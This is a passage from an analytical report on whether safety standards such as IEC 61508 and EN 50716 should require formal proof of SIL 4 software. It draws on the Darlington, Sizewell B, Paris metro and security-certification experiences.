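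The effect of citing the technical specification depends on the wording. If the reference is binding, developers who choose formal methods will have to follow the specification, and the intern's exercise will no longer be enough. Developers who choose other methods will be unaffected. The nuclear regulators' common position also sets conditions for formal methods without requiring them. Such a rule would give the recommendation a definite meaning, but it could also discourage some developers from using formal methods, which would carry obligations that a state diagram would not.

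### The case for leaving the method to the developer

In the introduction to the 2025 draft, the IEC gives two reasons for its flexible approach. The standard has to serve many industries, and the right safety measures depend on the application. It also has to last while the technology changes quickly. Requiring the formal methods that were popular in 1998 would have tied developers to notations such as Z and VDM, and might have excluded better tools that came later.

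A company that chooses its own methods has to think about whether they suit its product. If a standard prescribes every step, the company may concentrate on completing the steps instead. Britain's defence ministry moved to goal-based rules partly to let suppliers choose their methods, but it then found it hard to say how much evidence was enough.

The US National Research Council took a similar position in its 2007 report on dependable software. It said developers should state explicitly what they claim about a system and support each claim with evidence, but be free to choose how they build it. The report warned, however, that testing alone would rarely be enough for the most demanding claims. A developer who followed it could leave out proof, but would need other evidence of comparable strength. The report therefore gives the present tables less support than it may seem to.

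IEC 61508 does not require developers to provide evidence of comparable strength. The 2025 draft lets a developer claim the target failure rate for a function after meeting all the requirements in the standard. If proof remains optional, a developer who has proved the code and one who has only reviewed and tested it can therefore make the same SIL 4 claim.

Changing technology is a good reason not to name a particular technique in a standard, but a much weaker reason not to require a result. For example, it will still be worth proving in 2050 that the barrier is down whenever a train is in the section, whatever tools engineers use by then.

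A better argument for flexibility is that some developers cannot produce a proof. They may have bought an operating system without its source code, or have a product that has been used successfully for decades but has no formal specification. An absolute requirement would force them to replace software that may be good. But a committee could allow exceptions for these cases and still require proof from everybody else.

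### Do company interests explain the result?

Companies would bear the cost of a proof requirement, and they are well placed to influence the committees. Employers usually pay for the time experts spend on standards, so a manufacturer has more reason to send someone than a group of passengers does.

Some details of IEC 61508 fit this explanation. The standard's subcommittee works on industrial-process control, and Ladkin argued in 2013 that the standard therefore suits a pipe that may burst, where engineers can add a pressure sensor and a valve, better than a vehicle that may become unstable because of how the driver and the controls interact. The drafters of the third edition kept the old reference numbers for techniques so that companies would not have to edit their compliance tools extensively. Public participation also seems low. The British Standards Institution, the UK's national standards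 body, opened the IEC's draft to comment online, and its page showed zero comments, though people could also send them by email.

There is little sign, however, that companies used their influence to block the work on formal methods. The 2018 proposal won its vote comfortably but ran into trouble because too few countries sent experts. Companies that wanted to stop it would have done better to persuade their countries to vote against it.

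Public bodies do not require proof either. The nuclear regulators' common position does not require it, even though the regulators do not sell control systems. The British defence ministry required proof in its own standard for years, against its suppliers' wishes, and then dropped the requirement. Industry influence cannot be the whole explanation if organisations with much less commercial interest reached similar conclusions.

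Some companies also have a commercial interest in a requirement, because they sell proof tools or advice. Ladkin is affiliated with a company, Causalis, as well as a university. Shull reports that all the chief technology officers who took part in the US defence department's round tables in 2024 and 2025 supported stronger standards for cyber resilience. Supporting stronger standards in general is easier than accepting mandatory proof, but their support suggests that industry does not oppose every new obligation.

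Company interests probably influence the standards mainly through inertia. Suppliers, assessors and toolmakers have built their work around the existing tables, and each would have to spend money to change. The recommendation can therefore stay in place without any of them campaigning against proof.

### How could a committee word a requirement?

#### Naming a technique

The simplest change would be to make formal proof mandatory at SIL 4, but a proof of any property would then satisfy the rule. For example, the original crossing controller lowers the barrier whenever it receives an entry signal. A supplier could prove this in minutes and comply, even though the barrier would still rise in front of the second train.

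Naming a method, such as Z or model checking, would not help, because the supplier could still use that method to prove a useless property. A list of methods would also go out of date.

#### Requiring proved properties

Ladkin proposed in 2011 that IEC 61508 should require specific results. A developer would have to do the following:

- **Proposal A:** write an unambiguous, rigorous specification of what the software must do, check it for consistency and relative completeness, and put the methods and results in the safety case.
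- **Proposal B:** write a rigorous design and demonstrate formally that it fulfils the specification.
- **Proposal C:** choose one level of source code as the reference, and demonstrate that the code at that level fulfils the design.
- **Proposal D:** demonstrate that the object code fulfils that source code.
- **Proposal E:** demonstrate that run-time errors cannot cause a dangerous failure or contribute to one.

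Proposal C calls for a choice of level because a program may have several kinds of source code. A team that draws state machines and generates C code from them could treat either the state machines or the C code as the reference, but has to state which.

Ladkin calls a specification "rigorous" if it settles the borderline cases. At the crossing, somebody would have to decide whether a train halfway past the exit sensor is still in the section.

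Proposals A to D form a chain from the requirements to the program that runs. The faulty controller could not pass, because nobody can correctly demonstrate that it keeps the barrier down for two trains. The chain would still miss a broken sensor, or a danger that the specification's language leaves out, such as a trapped car. Ladkin considers routine testing essential for highly dependable systems, but had no complete proposal for it because nobody had defined precisely what unit and integration tests establish.

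The 2024 IEC technical specification covers the same five steps in the same order. It therefore includes most of Ladkin's idea, but not the obligation he wanted.

A drafter would need to specify what "rigorous" means, because the technical specification defines it in three ways. One definition requires formal inference, but another requires only that people carry out each step of a process attentively. If the rule left the meaning unclear, a supplier could claim that a painstaking review was a rigorous demonstration.

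The larger difficulty is feasibility. Proposals A to D would require software that is close to perfect, though only relative to a written specification. Ladkin himself considers perfect software feasible only for simple programs. AI has made proofs easier to produce, but a supplier without the source code for part of the system still cannot complete the chain of proofs.

A committee could start with Proposal E, which is the easiest to meet. Developers can exclude whole classes of run-time errors with a language such as SPARK and its tools, or show that the program catches the errors and handles them safely. Ladkin considered this normal good practice in 2011. But Proposal E alone would not rule out the faulty crossing controller, which raises the barrier at the wrong moment without any run-time error.

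#### Requiring assurance points

The committee could instead base the requirement on the technical specification and make SIL 4 developers establish certain assurance points. The definition of an assurance point requires only that the property *can* be proved, so a supplier could comply with a rule to "identify" or "address" assurance points without anyone having proved the properties.

The committee would also have to name the properties to be proved. If suppliers chose them, one could pick the useless theorem about the entry signal. A rule that closed both gaps could, for instance, require the developer to prove that the source code fulfils the safety requirements. That is close to what Ladkin proposed, with more precise definitions.

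#### Making omission harder to justify

A more modest change would be to keep the "highly recommended" rating but require developers to give better reasons for leaving proof out. IEC 61508 could require developers to agree their reasons with the assessor, which it has so far only advised. It could also rule out some reasons, such as the team's lack of training. In the railway standard, CENELEC would have to remove the approved combinations that leave out proof, because a developer who uses one of them hardly needs to give a reason.

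This wording would allow whatever an assessor could be persuaded to accept. Some assessors would be stricter than others, and a supplier might look for a lenient one. But the wording deals sensibly with bought-in software that nobody can prove, and it would probably meet less resistance in a vote. It would also produce a written record of why developers omit proof, which would help a later committee judge those reasons.

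#### Graded levels

The US defence department is considering a scheme that would increase the amount of proof in steps. The scheme is part of a draft strategy that the Senate Armed Services Committee requested in its report on the defence authorisation bill for 2026. The senators were worried about cyber attacks and noted that formal methods can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities, but they did not tell the department to require proof from contractors.

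At each of these "Ratcheting Levels", the contractor delivers something definite that the department can write into a contract. The last column of the table below applies the levels to the crossing controller.

| Level | What the contractor delivers | Would it expose the fault in the original controller? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A description of the system's architecture, extracted automatically | No |
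| L2 | Automated descriptions of all valid inputs at every interface | Perhaps, if a reader noticed that two entry signals can come in a row |
| L3 | A certificate of memory safety | No |
| L4 | Models, and proofs of stated properties | Yes, if the barrier rule is one of the stated properties |
| L5 | Specifications of correct behaviour, with proofs of security against defined threats | Yes, if the specification includes the barrier rule and the proofs cover it |

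Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. Attackers often exploit programs that lack it, so L3 is very useful to a defence buyer. It is less useful at a level crossing, where a memory-safe program can still raise the barrier at the wrong time. A safety committee that borrowed the scheme would have to replace the attackers at L5 with hazards. It would also have to decide who states the properties at L4, because if the supplier did, the useless theorem would again satisfy the scheme.

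The levels have a practical advantage over the other wordings because a project can start with cheap, largely automatic tools and add proofs later. Shull's slides suggest that many programmes could benefit from the lightweight end of the scale. The risk is that most programmes would never go beyond it. The committee would also have to match the levels to SILs, and Ladkin objects to grading software methods by SIL at all.

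Shull marks the strategy as pre-decisional, so the department may still change or abandon it. But if the department wants L4 for a particular weapon, it can require L4 in the contract without persuading 32 countries.

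## What happened where regulators, buyers and certifiers demanded proof?

Engineers who had to prove their software usually found faults that tests had missed. The cost depended heavily on when the demand came. A Canadian regulator asked for mathematical evidence after the code was finished, which held up a nuclear power station and cost its owner tens of millions of dollars in interest. The Paris transport operator asked for it before its supplier started work, and the project kept to its budget. Most of these demands have since changed or ended, but some of the organisations involved continued to prove software voluntarily.

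### Darlington: a proof at the last minute

Each reactor at the Darlington nuclear station, east of Toronto, has two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and the other injects a liquid that stops the reaction. They were the first reactor safety systems in Canada to rely on software. In June 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, told the station's owner, Ontario Hydro, that it had no objection in principle.

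By 1987 the software existed, but the board's staff could not tell whether it met its requirements. For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) interviewed people on every side of the argument that followed. The board hired David Parnas, a computer scientist, who found the code too hard to review and recommended a redesign. Ontario Hydro refused, saying that the code had a good history and that rewriting it could introduce new faults. In January 1989, with the station nearly ready, Parnas proposed letting Ontario Hydro keep its code if it showed mathematically that the code met its requirements.

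One team wrote the requirements as tables. A second team worked backwards from the code and wrote tables that gave the outputs of each routine in terms of its inputs. A third compared the two sets. For the repaired level-crossing controller, a table for the exit signal might look like this:

| Counter when the signal arrives | New value of the counter | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| *c* > 1 | *c* − 1 | Stays down |
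| *c* = 1 | 0 | Rises |

Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, give two conditions that a proper table must meet. If the conditions in its rows are *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, then:

- *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are never true together, for any two different rows
- *P*₁ or *P*₂ or … or *P*ₙ is always true

The crossing table meets the first condition but not the second, because it does not cover an exit signal that arrives when the counter is zero. Anyone who checks the table row by row will notice the gap, even if they had not thought of that case beforehand.

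The Darlington teams did nearly all of this by hand, laying out the tables in Microsoft Excel. *Parnas Tables*, a talk by Kelly, a retired member of the team, shows that one routine with 34 executable lines needed about 21 pages of tables. Up to 30 people worked on the verification at once. Alan Wassyng, a consultant hired for six weeks, stayed for nearly ten months. The method was still changing as the teams used it, and the end was always "two weeks away". The inspection of the first system began in August 1989. The board issued a full-power licence in February 1990, after the inspection of the second system.

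### What the Darlington inspection cost and found

Estimates of the cost differ widely. Craigen and colleagues' survey puts the effort at 35 person-years and the cost at about C$4 million, a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers. Kelly gives $18 million in one place and "upwards of" $30 million in another. The $18 million is a rough figure that seems to be based on 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. The survey's figure is probably more careful, since the participants reviewed a draft, but it may not include all the overtime.

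The delay probably cost more than the work. According to the survey, problems with the shutdown system delayed the licence by at least two or three months and perhaps by as much as a year. Each month cost Ontario Hydro C$20 million in interest, so even two months would have cost C$40 million. Kelly's figure for interest, $1.8 million a day, is nearly three times as high. Ontario Hydro had expected to save C$1 million by using computers. Parnas pointed out that the station also had trouble with vibration and bearings, so the software may not have caused all of the delay.

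Participants still disagreed about the results years later. Parnas said the inspection exposed a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed, and that an ambiguity in the documents had caused it. Ontario Hydro and AECL, which developed the systems, maintained that nobody had found a safety problem. According to the survey, the inspectors found discrepancies, and the developers changed the code in the few cases where safety was an issue. Kelly thought the exercise had not made the station safer, and complained that it ignored the compiler, the timing and the small operating kernel underneath the program.

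Ontario Hydro had also tried fault tree analysis, which its consultant Nancy Leveson recommended. In this method, engineers start from a dangerous event and work backwards to its possible causes. They found no error that could cause a hazard, but made 42 changes to the code as a result. Kelly recalls that the regulator did not consider this enough. The tables did persuade the regulator, and everyone interviewed for the survey agreed that the station should have its licence. So the inspection produced confidence but had only a modest effect on the software.

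### Darlington's second version

The licence required Ontario Hydro to redesign the software, which the board judged acceptable for the present but "unsuitable in the longer term". *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) explains that the first licence allowed no changes to the shutdown systems. After any change, the regulator might have needed the whole inspection repeated.

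Ontario Hydro and AECL wrote their own standard instead of returning to ordinary development with better documents. Its first principle is that developers shall document the required behaviour using mathematical functions. Lawford and Wassyng say that the regulator did not force the companies to write mathematical requirements this time. Both men have a professional interest in the method, but the choice suggests that the companies saw value in it, because Ontario Hydro had just paid heavily for a proof it had not wanted.

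In the new process, engineers had to show that the design met this equation:

REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN

REQ is the required behaviour, from physical quantities in the reactor to physical actions. IN is the hardware that turns those quantities into numbers, SOF is the software design, and OUT is the hardware that turns the results into actions. The circles mean "applied after", so the right-hand side reads from right to left. In Lawford and Wassyng's example, a sensor turns a temperature of 500.3 kelvin into 3.4 volts, and a converter turns the voltage into the number 2,785. The software turns that number back into 500 kelvin before computing its response.

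Nobody could prove the equation for the whole system in one step, so the engineers divided it into more than 200 blocks. They proved about 70% of these using PVS, a theorem prover. They argued the rest by hand because those blocks also involved timing or the order in which the program ran. After any change to the documents, they could rerun the PVS proofs overnight and see from the list of failures where the change mattered.

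The developers did not get the full benefit of the tools because they repeated all of the tools' work by hand, in case an error in a tool had let a fault through. The regulator had less work to do. It agreed to the process beforehand and then examined only one part of the finished system in detail. The developers could not predict which part it would choose.

According to Craigen and colleagues, the experience also made some managers hesitate to replace old hardware with computers, even where the change made economic and technical sense, because they feared the cost of licensing. A strict rule about proof can therefore lead a company to avoid software altogether. This may be safer for a simple function, but it leaves ageing equipment in service.

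### Sizewell B and the operator's own checks

British regulators faced a similar problem at about the same time with Sizewell B, the country's first nuclear station to use a computer as its first line of defence, with a hard-wired system as backup. In June 1989 a member of parliament asked whether the government would extend the draft Defence Standard 00-55 to such reactors. The minister answered that the standard was still being developed and that the reactors would need the nuclear inspectorate's approval (Hansard, 1989). The inspectorate published its safety requirements for the software. According to another minister's answer, in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectorate would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, use the software without an acceptable safety case.

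Analysts examined the code of the primary protection system with MALPAS, one of the tools that came out of the government research at Malvern. As at Darlington, they were analysing software that others had already written. Ward (1993) therefore called the analysis "retrospective" in the paper's title, *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*.

British nuclear operators still do this kind of work. For a later reactor design, the UK EPR, the Office for Nuclear Regulation listed "independent confidence building activities" for the protection system, meaning checks on the product that do not rely on the supplier, including statistical testing and static analysis. In 2020 the engineering company Atkins won the contract to use MALPAS to verify the protection software for Hinkley Point C, the first British station of that design. Modern Power Systems'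 *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* calls this the biggest formal proof yet attempted with the tool. The contract starts with a trial analysis to establish the method, a step the Darlington teams had no time for.

EDF, which is building Hinkley Point C, requires static analysis in its independent checks on software in the highest safety class and expects it in the class below. MathWorks, which sells EDF the tools, describes this in a customer story, *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace*. In the highest class, analysts also use a tool that can prove the absence of run-time errors. They must then decide which of its warnings point to genuine defects, a skill the consultancy Adelard teaches in its *Workshop at SSS 26*, drawing on its work with EDF. A proof that covers only run-time errors is much weaker than the one the Darlington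 engineers had to produce.

### Paris: from the RER to line 14

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, has dealt with proof for longer than almost any other buyer. Its first case was SACEM, a system that controls the speed of trains on line A of the RER, the regional railway. SACEM let trains run two minutes apart instead of two and a half, so RATP did not have to build another line.

The supplier, a consortium led by GEC Alsthom, chose to prove parts of the code correct because its managers thought exhaustive testing would be impossible. RATP then wanted to "validate the validation", so it had the software specified again from the top down, using an early form of the B method. In B, engineers begin with an abstract specification, add detail in steps, and prove at each step that the new version satisfies the one before.

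Published counts of the results differ. *HLL Tutorial by RATP* (Blanc and Ordioni, 2019) reports more than ten unsafe scenarios, all corrected before the system entered service in 1989. Craigen and colleagues report 15 to 20 differences between the new specification and the earlier work, not all of them necessarily dangerous. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) adds that unsafe behaviour had appeared in track trials after the ordinary validation was supposedly complete. RATP had seen no unsafe behaviour in the 26 years since.

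According to the survey, the formal work took 120,000 hours for about 9,000 lines of safety-critical code, or roughly 13 hours a line, and the developers saved nothing on testing. GEC Alsthom still kept the method, using B for a speed control system for the French national railways, where it dropped part of the proof to meet a deadline, and then for all the software of a train protection system in Calcutta. The company believed that B made software easier to validate and that a proof would help it sell abroad.

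RATP went further with line 14, the first driverless metro line in Paris. From 1993 it paid for the development of Atelier B, a set of commercial tools for the B method, and in 1995 it required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use B for the software that keeps trains from colliding. According to *An Introduction to Formal Methods for the Development of Safety-critical Applications* (Haxthausen, 2010), a report for the Danish railway authority, the engineers found many errors while constructing the proofs and none in the tests that followed. They skipped the unit tests that EN 50716 would now require and stayed within the original budget.

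Paris Metro Line 14 opened in 1998, and Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that its software had never needed modification. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that software first developed with B still controls the trains on the extended line. Bonvoisin works for RATP and CLEARSY sells Atelier B, so neither is impartial. But a serious fault on a busy driverless line would have been hard to conceal for so long.

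Matra's successor, Siemens, also used B again, for the automatic shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport, which opened in 2007. Haxthausen and Lecomte, looking back over several decades of formal methods on the railways, still treat B as one of the two most prominent approaches. (Lecomte works for CLEARSY.)

### Why RATP stopped requiring B

When RATP began to renew its older lines in the early 2000s, only two signalling suppliers, Alstom and Siemens, used B. European procurement rules require fair competition, so RATP could not require a method that excluded the other suppliers. Bonvoisin quotes the compromise in RATP's tenders, which called for a proof using B or another method of "equivalent proving capacity". Blanc and Ordioni say RATP had to remove even this clause.

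The railway standard EN 50128, published in 2001, made it harder for RATP to get proof from suppliers because the standard did not require it. A supplier could now answer RATP's request by saying that its usual process already met the European standard. Bonvoisin lists this as one reason some suppliers settled on semi-formal methods. A recommendation in a standard can therefore weaken the position of a buyer who wants more than the standard requires.

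B also did not suit some of the work. RATP tried it for interlockings, the systems that stop signallers from setting conflicting routes. According to Bonvoisin (2017), a set of slides with the same title as the 2016 paper, RATP gave it up because no supplier had built a computerised interlocking with B and the language was too far from what signalling engineers knew. RATP switched to model checking, which worked with the suppliers' own designs.

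RATP's first answer to the procurement problem was to supply the proof tools itself. It gave a toolkit called Prover Certifier to Ansaldo and Thales, who could use it on software they had developed in their usual way. From 2010 it went a step further and began doing proofs on its own account, with a method called PERF. RATP's engineers proceed as follows:

1. They translate the supplier's code automatically into a language called HLL.
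2. They write the safety rules in HLL, along with their assumptions about the trains and the track.
3. A proof engine tries to prove each rule by the same kind of argument as in the level-crossing proof.
4. If the rule fails, they study the counterexample. If the engine can't decide, they look for an intermediate statement that will help it, like *c* = *n*.

Bonvoisin reports that each time RATP used PERF, it found unsafe bugs that validation had missed, and that the supplier could fix them before the line opened. This is strong evidence for proof as a final check, because RATP was examining finished software from suppliers that had followed a recognised safety-critical process.

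The first use of PERF on a project costs about as much as conventional assessment, largely because RATP has to adapt its tools to the supplier's way of working. Later versions of the same software are much cheaper to check. Where proof replaced validation tests, total validation work fell by roughly 25%. Blanc and Ordioni report that the translators do not easily handle handwritten C or Ada, and that describing the track for one of line 5's five zones took 150,000 lines of HLL. Even so, RATP assesses every safety-critical system independently before it goes into service and uses PERF "whenever possible", according to *B-PERFect*, a paper on extending the method to software developed with B.

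RATP has also adopted an approach used in New York. When Thales was installing new train control on the subway's Flushing line, CLEARSY wrote a formal proof of the safety argument for the whole system. Such a proof covers how the trains, trackside equipment and existing signals work together, rather than the code. It can expose a danger that each supplier assumed another would handle. RATP started a similar project in April 2016 because parts of its train control system come from different companies and nobody could easily guarantee that the safety argument was complete.

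### Security certificates that require proof

Security certifiers, unlike the safety committees, have made formal methods compulsory at the top of their rating scales. In the United States, a computer system could receive the highest security rating, A1, only if its developers had used formal methods. E6, the top level of the European ITSEC scheme, had a similar rule. Haxthausen treats E6 as equivalent to EAL7, the top level of the Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products.

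Ford Aerospace built its Multinet Gateway, which connects computer networks that carry sensitive data, under a contract that required formal methods. Craigen and colleagues found mixed results. One engineer said that the proofs never revealed a problem with the security specification. Another trusted the gateway more than comparable systems, and the testers used the formal specification to derive tests that exposed coding errors. The specification seems to have been more useful than the proofs. Afterwards, the rest of the company showed no interest in formal methods. Its managers saw them as a requirement of that one contract, and few of its staff had the mathematical training.

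Mondex, an electronic cash card developed by a group led by the British bank NatWest, became the first product to reach E6, in 1999. The software company Logica, with help from Oxford University, wrote the specification in Z and proved by hand that the design had the required security properties. This work revealed a bug in a secondary protocol, which the developers fixed. Testers found no bugs in the parts the formal work covered.

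These rules affect few products because a company chooses which level to apply for. NatWest needed the strongest possible assurance, since anyone who broke the card's security could create money. A company with less at stake can apply for a lower level and avoid the proof, unless its customers object. A supplier of safety equipment has less freedom, because the SIL follows from the danger the function controls.

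The highest rating, A1, could also put off people who liked formal methods. Rick Kuhn of the US standards institute NIST proposed stronger security criteria based on formal methods, but without "all the baggage" of an A1 evaluation. He later voluntarily used a free proof tool on an access card NIST was developing and found a significant security flaw before the software was complete.

### What made the practice last

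Demands to use formal methods have had mixed results. Ford Aerospace had a contract that asked for them but dropped them afterwards, while Ontario Hydro fought the demand and then adopted them. Many people in industry think pressure from above would help. *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, a study of the American aerospace industry, concludes that a top-level decision to use formal methods can overcome most of the barriers, and recommends that customers ask for them in future contracts.

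A likely reason is what each company had to do next. Ontario Hydro was going to run and modify its shutdown systems for decades, and every change would have meant another argument with the regulator. Proofs that engineers could rerun overnight solved that problem. RATP also keeps its lines running for decades, and it saves most when a supplier delivers a new version. GEC Alsthom could reuse its experience on each new railway, whereas Ford Aerospace had to satisfy one customer once. This explanation is tentative because there are so few cases, and more of the accounts come from people who were pleased with the outcome than from people who weren't.

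The notation also had to suit the people who would use and maintain it. According to Lawford and Wassyng, an outside expert who writes a separate formal version of the design often finds some errors, publishes a paper and leaves, and nobody else understands the formal version well enough to keep it up to date. Darlington's nuclear engineers could read the tables themselves, so the company needed only one set of documents.

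The demands were much easier to bear when both sides agreed on them early. After the first licence, Ontario Hydro and AECL complained that the regulator had changed the rules while they were designing the system. The second time, both sides settled the process in advance. Wassyng and colleagues say this was possible because the regulator dealt with only a few companies and had time to discuss the details with them. The IEC can't do that with every supplier that uses its standards, so it would have to put the same detail into the standard.

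RATP and the British nuclear operators found a more durable arrangement by doing the analysis themselves, which spares them from having to persuade a supplier to change how it works or exclude anyone from a tender. They need skilled staff or consultants to do this, as well as the source code, which a supplier may refuse to hand over.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software describes this problem for smart sensors, which contain their own processors and software. Nuclear operators buy too few of them to have much influence on the manufacturers, who want to protect their designs. The task force still requires operators to do their own checks. It expects them to analyse the source code if the sensor may fail no more than once in 100 demands. An operator that can't get the code has to show that it tried and that no suitable alternative exists, and then rely on statistical testing.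 Alternatively, it can use several different sensors with less demanding targets.

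## What would change if proof were required?

If suppliers had to prove SIL 4 software safe, much of the new work would go into writing exact safety rules and checking the assumptions behind them. Most of today's tests would stay unless the committees dropped them. Past cases suggest that suppliers would shrink the critical part of their software and that assessors would struggle at first. Machine learning would be the hardest case, because engineers can prove some facts about neural networks but seldom the ones that safety depends on.

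### One interlocking under two rules

Suppose a supplier sells a SIL 4 interlocking, made up of a general program and data for each station. Under EN 50716 it can reach SIL 4 with state diagrams, static analysis and tests, as the level-crossing supplier did. Now suppose the committee adds one clause: the supplier must prove that the software obeys the railway's safety rules and that no run-time error can occur. The railway writes the rules, so the supplier cannot pick useless ones. Three of them might read:

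- Two routes that share track are never set at the same time.
- Points do not move while a train is on them or a route over them is set.
- A signal shows "proceed" only if every section of its route is clear and all the points on it are locked.

| | EN 50716 today | With proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 47 items, none of them a proof | Also formal safety rules, a list of assumptions and a record of the proofs |
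| Staff | Nine defined roles | The same roles, some with training in proof |
| Tools | Compiler, static analysers, test tools | Also a prover, with evidence that it can be trusted |
| Component tests | Mandatory | Mandatory, unless the committee relaxes this |
| Tests of the whole software | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Station data | Tests, checklists and reviews | Also a proof for each station |
| Assessor | Cannot reject an approved combination for lacking a proof | Also judges the rules, the assumptions and the proofs |
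| Later changes | Impact analysis and new tests | Also repaired proofs |

**Requirements and documents.** The formal version of the first rule is short. For any two routes *i* and *j* that share track:

not (*i* is set and *j* is set)

A station with 40 routes has 780 pairs of routes (40 × 39 ÷ 2). A tester could try every pair, but a proof covers every sequence of events. A fault may appear only after a particular sequence, for instance when a signaller cancels one route and requests another within the same second.

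Requiring proof need not add much paperwork. CENELEC lets suppliers combine documents, so the formal rules could go into the requirements specification and the proofs into a verification report. The main addition is the list of assumptions. The third rule depends on sensors correctly reporting whether a section is clear, so someone has to show that the sensors work, and the railway has to keep them working for decades.

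Programmers and verifiers would need training, as Airbus's developers did. CENELEC lists the competencies for each of the nine roles, and none of the lists mentions logic or proof. The verifier, for example, must be competent in "various verification approaches". The programmers would probably write the intermediate statements that a proof needs, since they know how the code works. The verifier would then have to confirm that nobody had set the prover to assume a difficult step instead of proving it.

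The documentation table already includes a report on the validation of tools, and that report would probably need to cover the prover. Tests give some protection against a faulty prover, so a supplier that dropped tests because of the proofs would need better evidence that the prover works than one that kept them all.

The cost of the new rule depends heavily on whether the committee lets proof replace unit tests, as aviation does. On SHOLIS, the helicopter advice system, unit testing took about four times as much effort as the proofs, although the team proved only the critical code against its specification. The rule might therefore save money if it let proof replace unit tests, but not if it only added proof. Developers would still have to run tests on the real equipment in either case.

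The supplier can prove once that the program obeys the safety rules with any station data that meet certain conditions, and then check only those conditions for each station. One condition would be that the data mark two routes as conflicting whenever they share track. If an engineer leaves out a pair, the check fails and the tool reports the missing pair. But the tool compares the data with a track plan, so somebody still has to make sure that the plan matches the track.

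The assessor's task would change most. Suppose a train has passed the signal at the start of its route but has not yet reached the points when the signaller cancels the route. The second rule then allows the points to move just as the train arrives, because no route is set and no train is on them. The supplier could prove that its software obeys this rule, and the train could still derail. An assessor who knows only logic might accept the proof, whereas one who knows railways would ask what holds the route once a train is approaching. But without knowing logic too, that assessor might miss a difference between the English rule and the formal one.

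A thought experiment in *IEC 61508 Case Study* (Ladkin, 2013) shows what happens when nobody has settled what a proof must establish. A developer uses SPARK to write software that compares three altimeters on a surveillance drone and follows the majority. The developer has proved that the software passes on the altimeters' reading when all three agree, but the dangerous case is when one is faulty and the other two are right. The regulator wants to know that the drone will drift into the neighbourhood fewer than 2.5 times in a million hours. The developer answers that experienced people used state-of-the-art methods, and the regulator refuses approval. Ladkin leaves the reader to judge who is right. If a rule had named the properties to be proved, the regulator could have asked for a proof of the two-against-one case, although that still would not have produced a failure rate.

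**Later changes.** If the railway adds a siding, the supplier changes the data and reruns the check. If the supplier changes the general program, it also has to repair the proof. CENELEC requires at least the same expertise and tools for maintenance as for the original development, so a supplier that hired consultants to write the proofs would need equally skilled people for as long as it supports the product. CENELEC also expects measures to protect the railway while engineers investigate a reported problem. For example, a temporary speed restriction could give them time to finish a proof.

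### Effects on suppliers and their products

Requiring proof would probably increase the use of formal methods and lead to better tools. After RATP required the B method on line 14 of the Paris metro, the supplier's successor chose to use it again. Toolmakers would also have a stronger reason to invest if every SIL 4 supplier needed a prover.

Even if proof were required, the market might stay small. SIL 4 products are rare, few signalling suppliers adopted the B method, and Ford Aerospace dropped formal methods after one contract. A requirement in a standard would last longer than a contract, so it might have a larger effect, but this is an inference.

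If only critical code needs a proof, suppliers will try to write less of it and separate it into a smaller safety kernel. Past practice gives some support for this, because the SHOLIS engineers reserved their most demanding proofs for the critical part of the system.

For the interlocking, the supplier might move the signaller's display, the event log and the timetable functions to another computer, leaving a small kernel that grants or refuses requests. This is a good design with or without a proof, but the supplier then has to show that the other software cannot disturb the kernel. Separation can also hide a danger. If the display shows the signaller an out-of-date picture of the track, the kernel may correctly grant a request that the signaller should never have made.

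**Requiring proof only at SIL 4 would create pressure to claim a lower SIL**, though this is an inference. Suppose the hazard analysis gives a function a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, which is SIL 4. If the railway adds an independent safeguard that catches nine failures in ten, the software's target becomes 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is SIL 3, and proof is no longer required.

That may be a good outcome, because a real safeguard reduces the risk, and a mechanical one may protect against mistakes in the specification that a proof would miss. The danger is that somebody claims too much credit for a safeguard that catches only half of the failures. The committee could weaken the incentive by applying the rule at SIL 3 as well, since EN 50716 already treats SIL 3 and SIL 4 alike. The supplier would then have to justify a much larger risk reduction to escape the rule. Railways also tend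 to set the SIL of an interlocking themselves, which leaves the supplier less room to argue.

Some companies might avoid software altogether, as some managers at Ontario Hydro were inclined to do after Darlington.

A proof requirement could lead to token compliance. Airbus saw a mild form of this when some of its developers wrote contracts to fit code they had already written. It responded with stricter checks, but it was checking its own staff's work and wanted the proofs to be useful. A supplier that wanted only a certificate would have less reason to check. AI makes token compliance easier, because an agent can now produce thousands of true but irrelevant theorems with little effort.

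But suppliers can comply in name only under the present rules too. In Ladkin's thought experiment, the unpaid developer hands over an ISO 9000 quality certificate, which costs nothing, and suggests that the customer assume the software was written by magic. A tester can likewise reach full coverage without running a test that includes a second train. A competent assessor can recognize a useless theorem more easily than a large set of weak tests, because a theorem states exactly what it establishes.

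### Effects on assessors, old software and small firms

There is fairly strong evidence that requiring proof would cause a shortage of competent assessors. The regulator at Darlington had to bring in an outside expert, and the IEC's own project on formal methods nearly failed for lack of experts. If SIL 4 proof became compulsory on a fixed date, the certification firms would all be looking for the same few people.

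A machine-checked proof reduces the assessor's work, because the assessor does not have to read the proof but only to understand the theorem, the assumptions and the evidence for the tool. In the second round at Darlington, the regulator examined only one part of the system in detail. The third edition of IEC 61508 would also help a little, because it contains, according to the IEC's list of changes, more detailed requirements on people's competence and on the independence of those who check the work. If a committee announced a proof requirement several years ahead, assessors would have time to train, although nobody can be sure that enough of them would do so before the deadline.

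The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software accepts that convincing operating experience may support the case for existing software. An absolute proof requirement would exclude such software, despite its good record, if nobody could prove it correct, and a replacement might contain new faults. This is inference, but it follows almost directly from the requirement.

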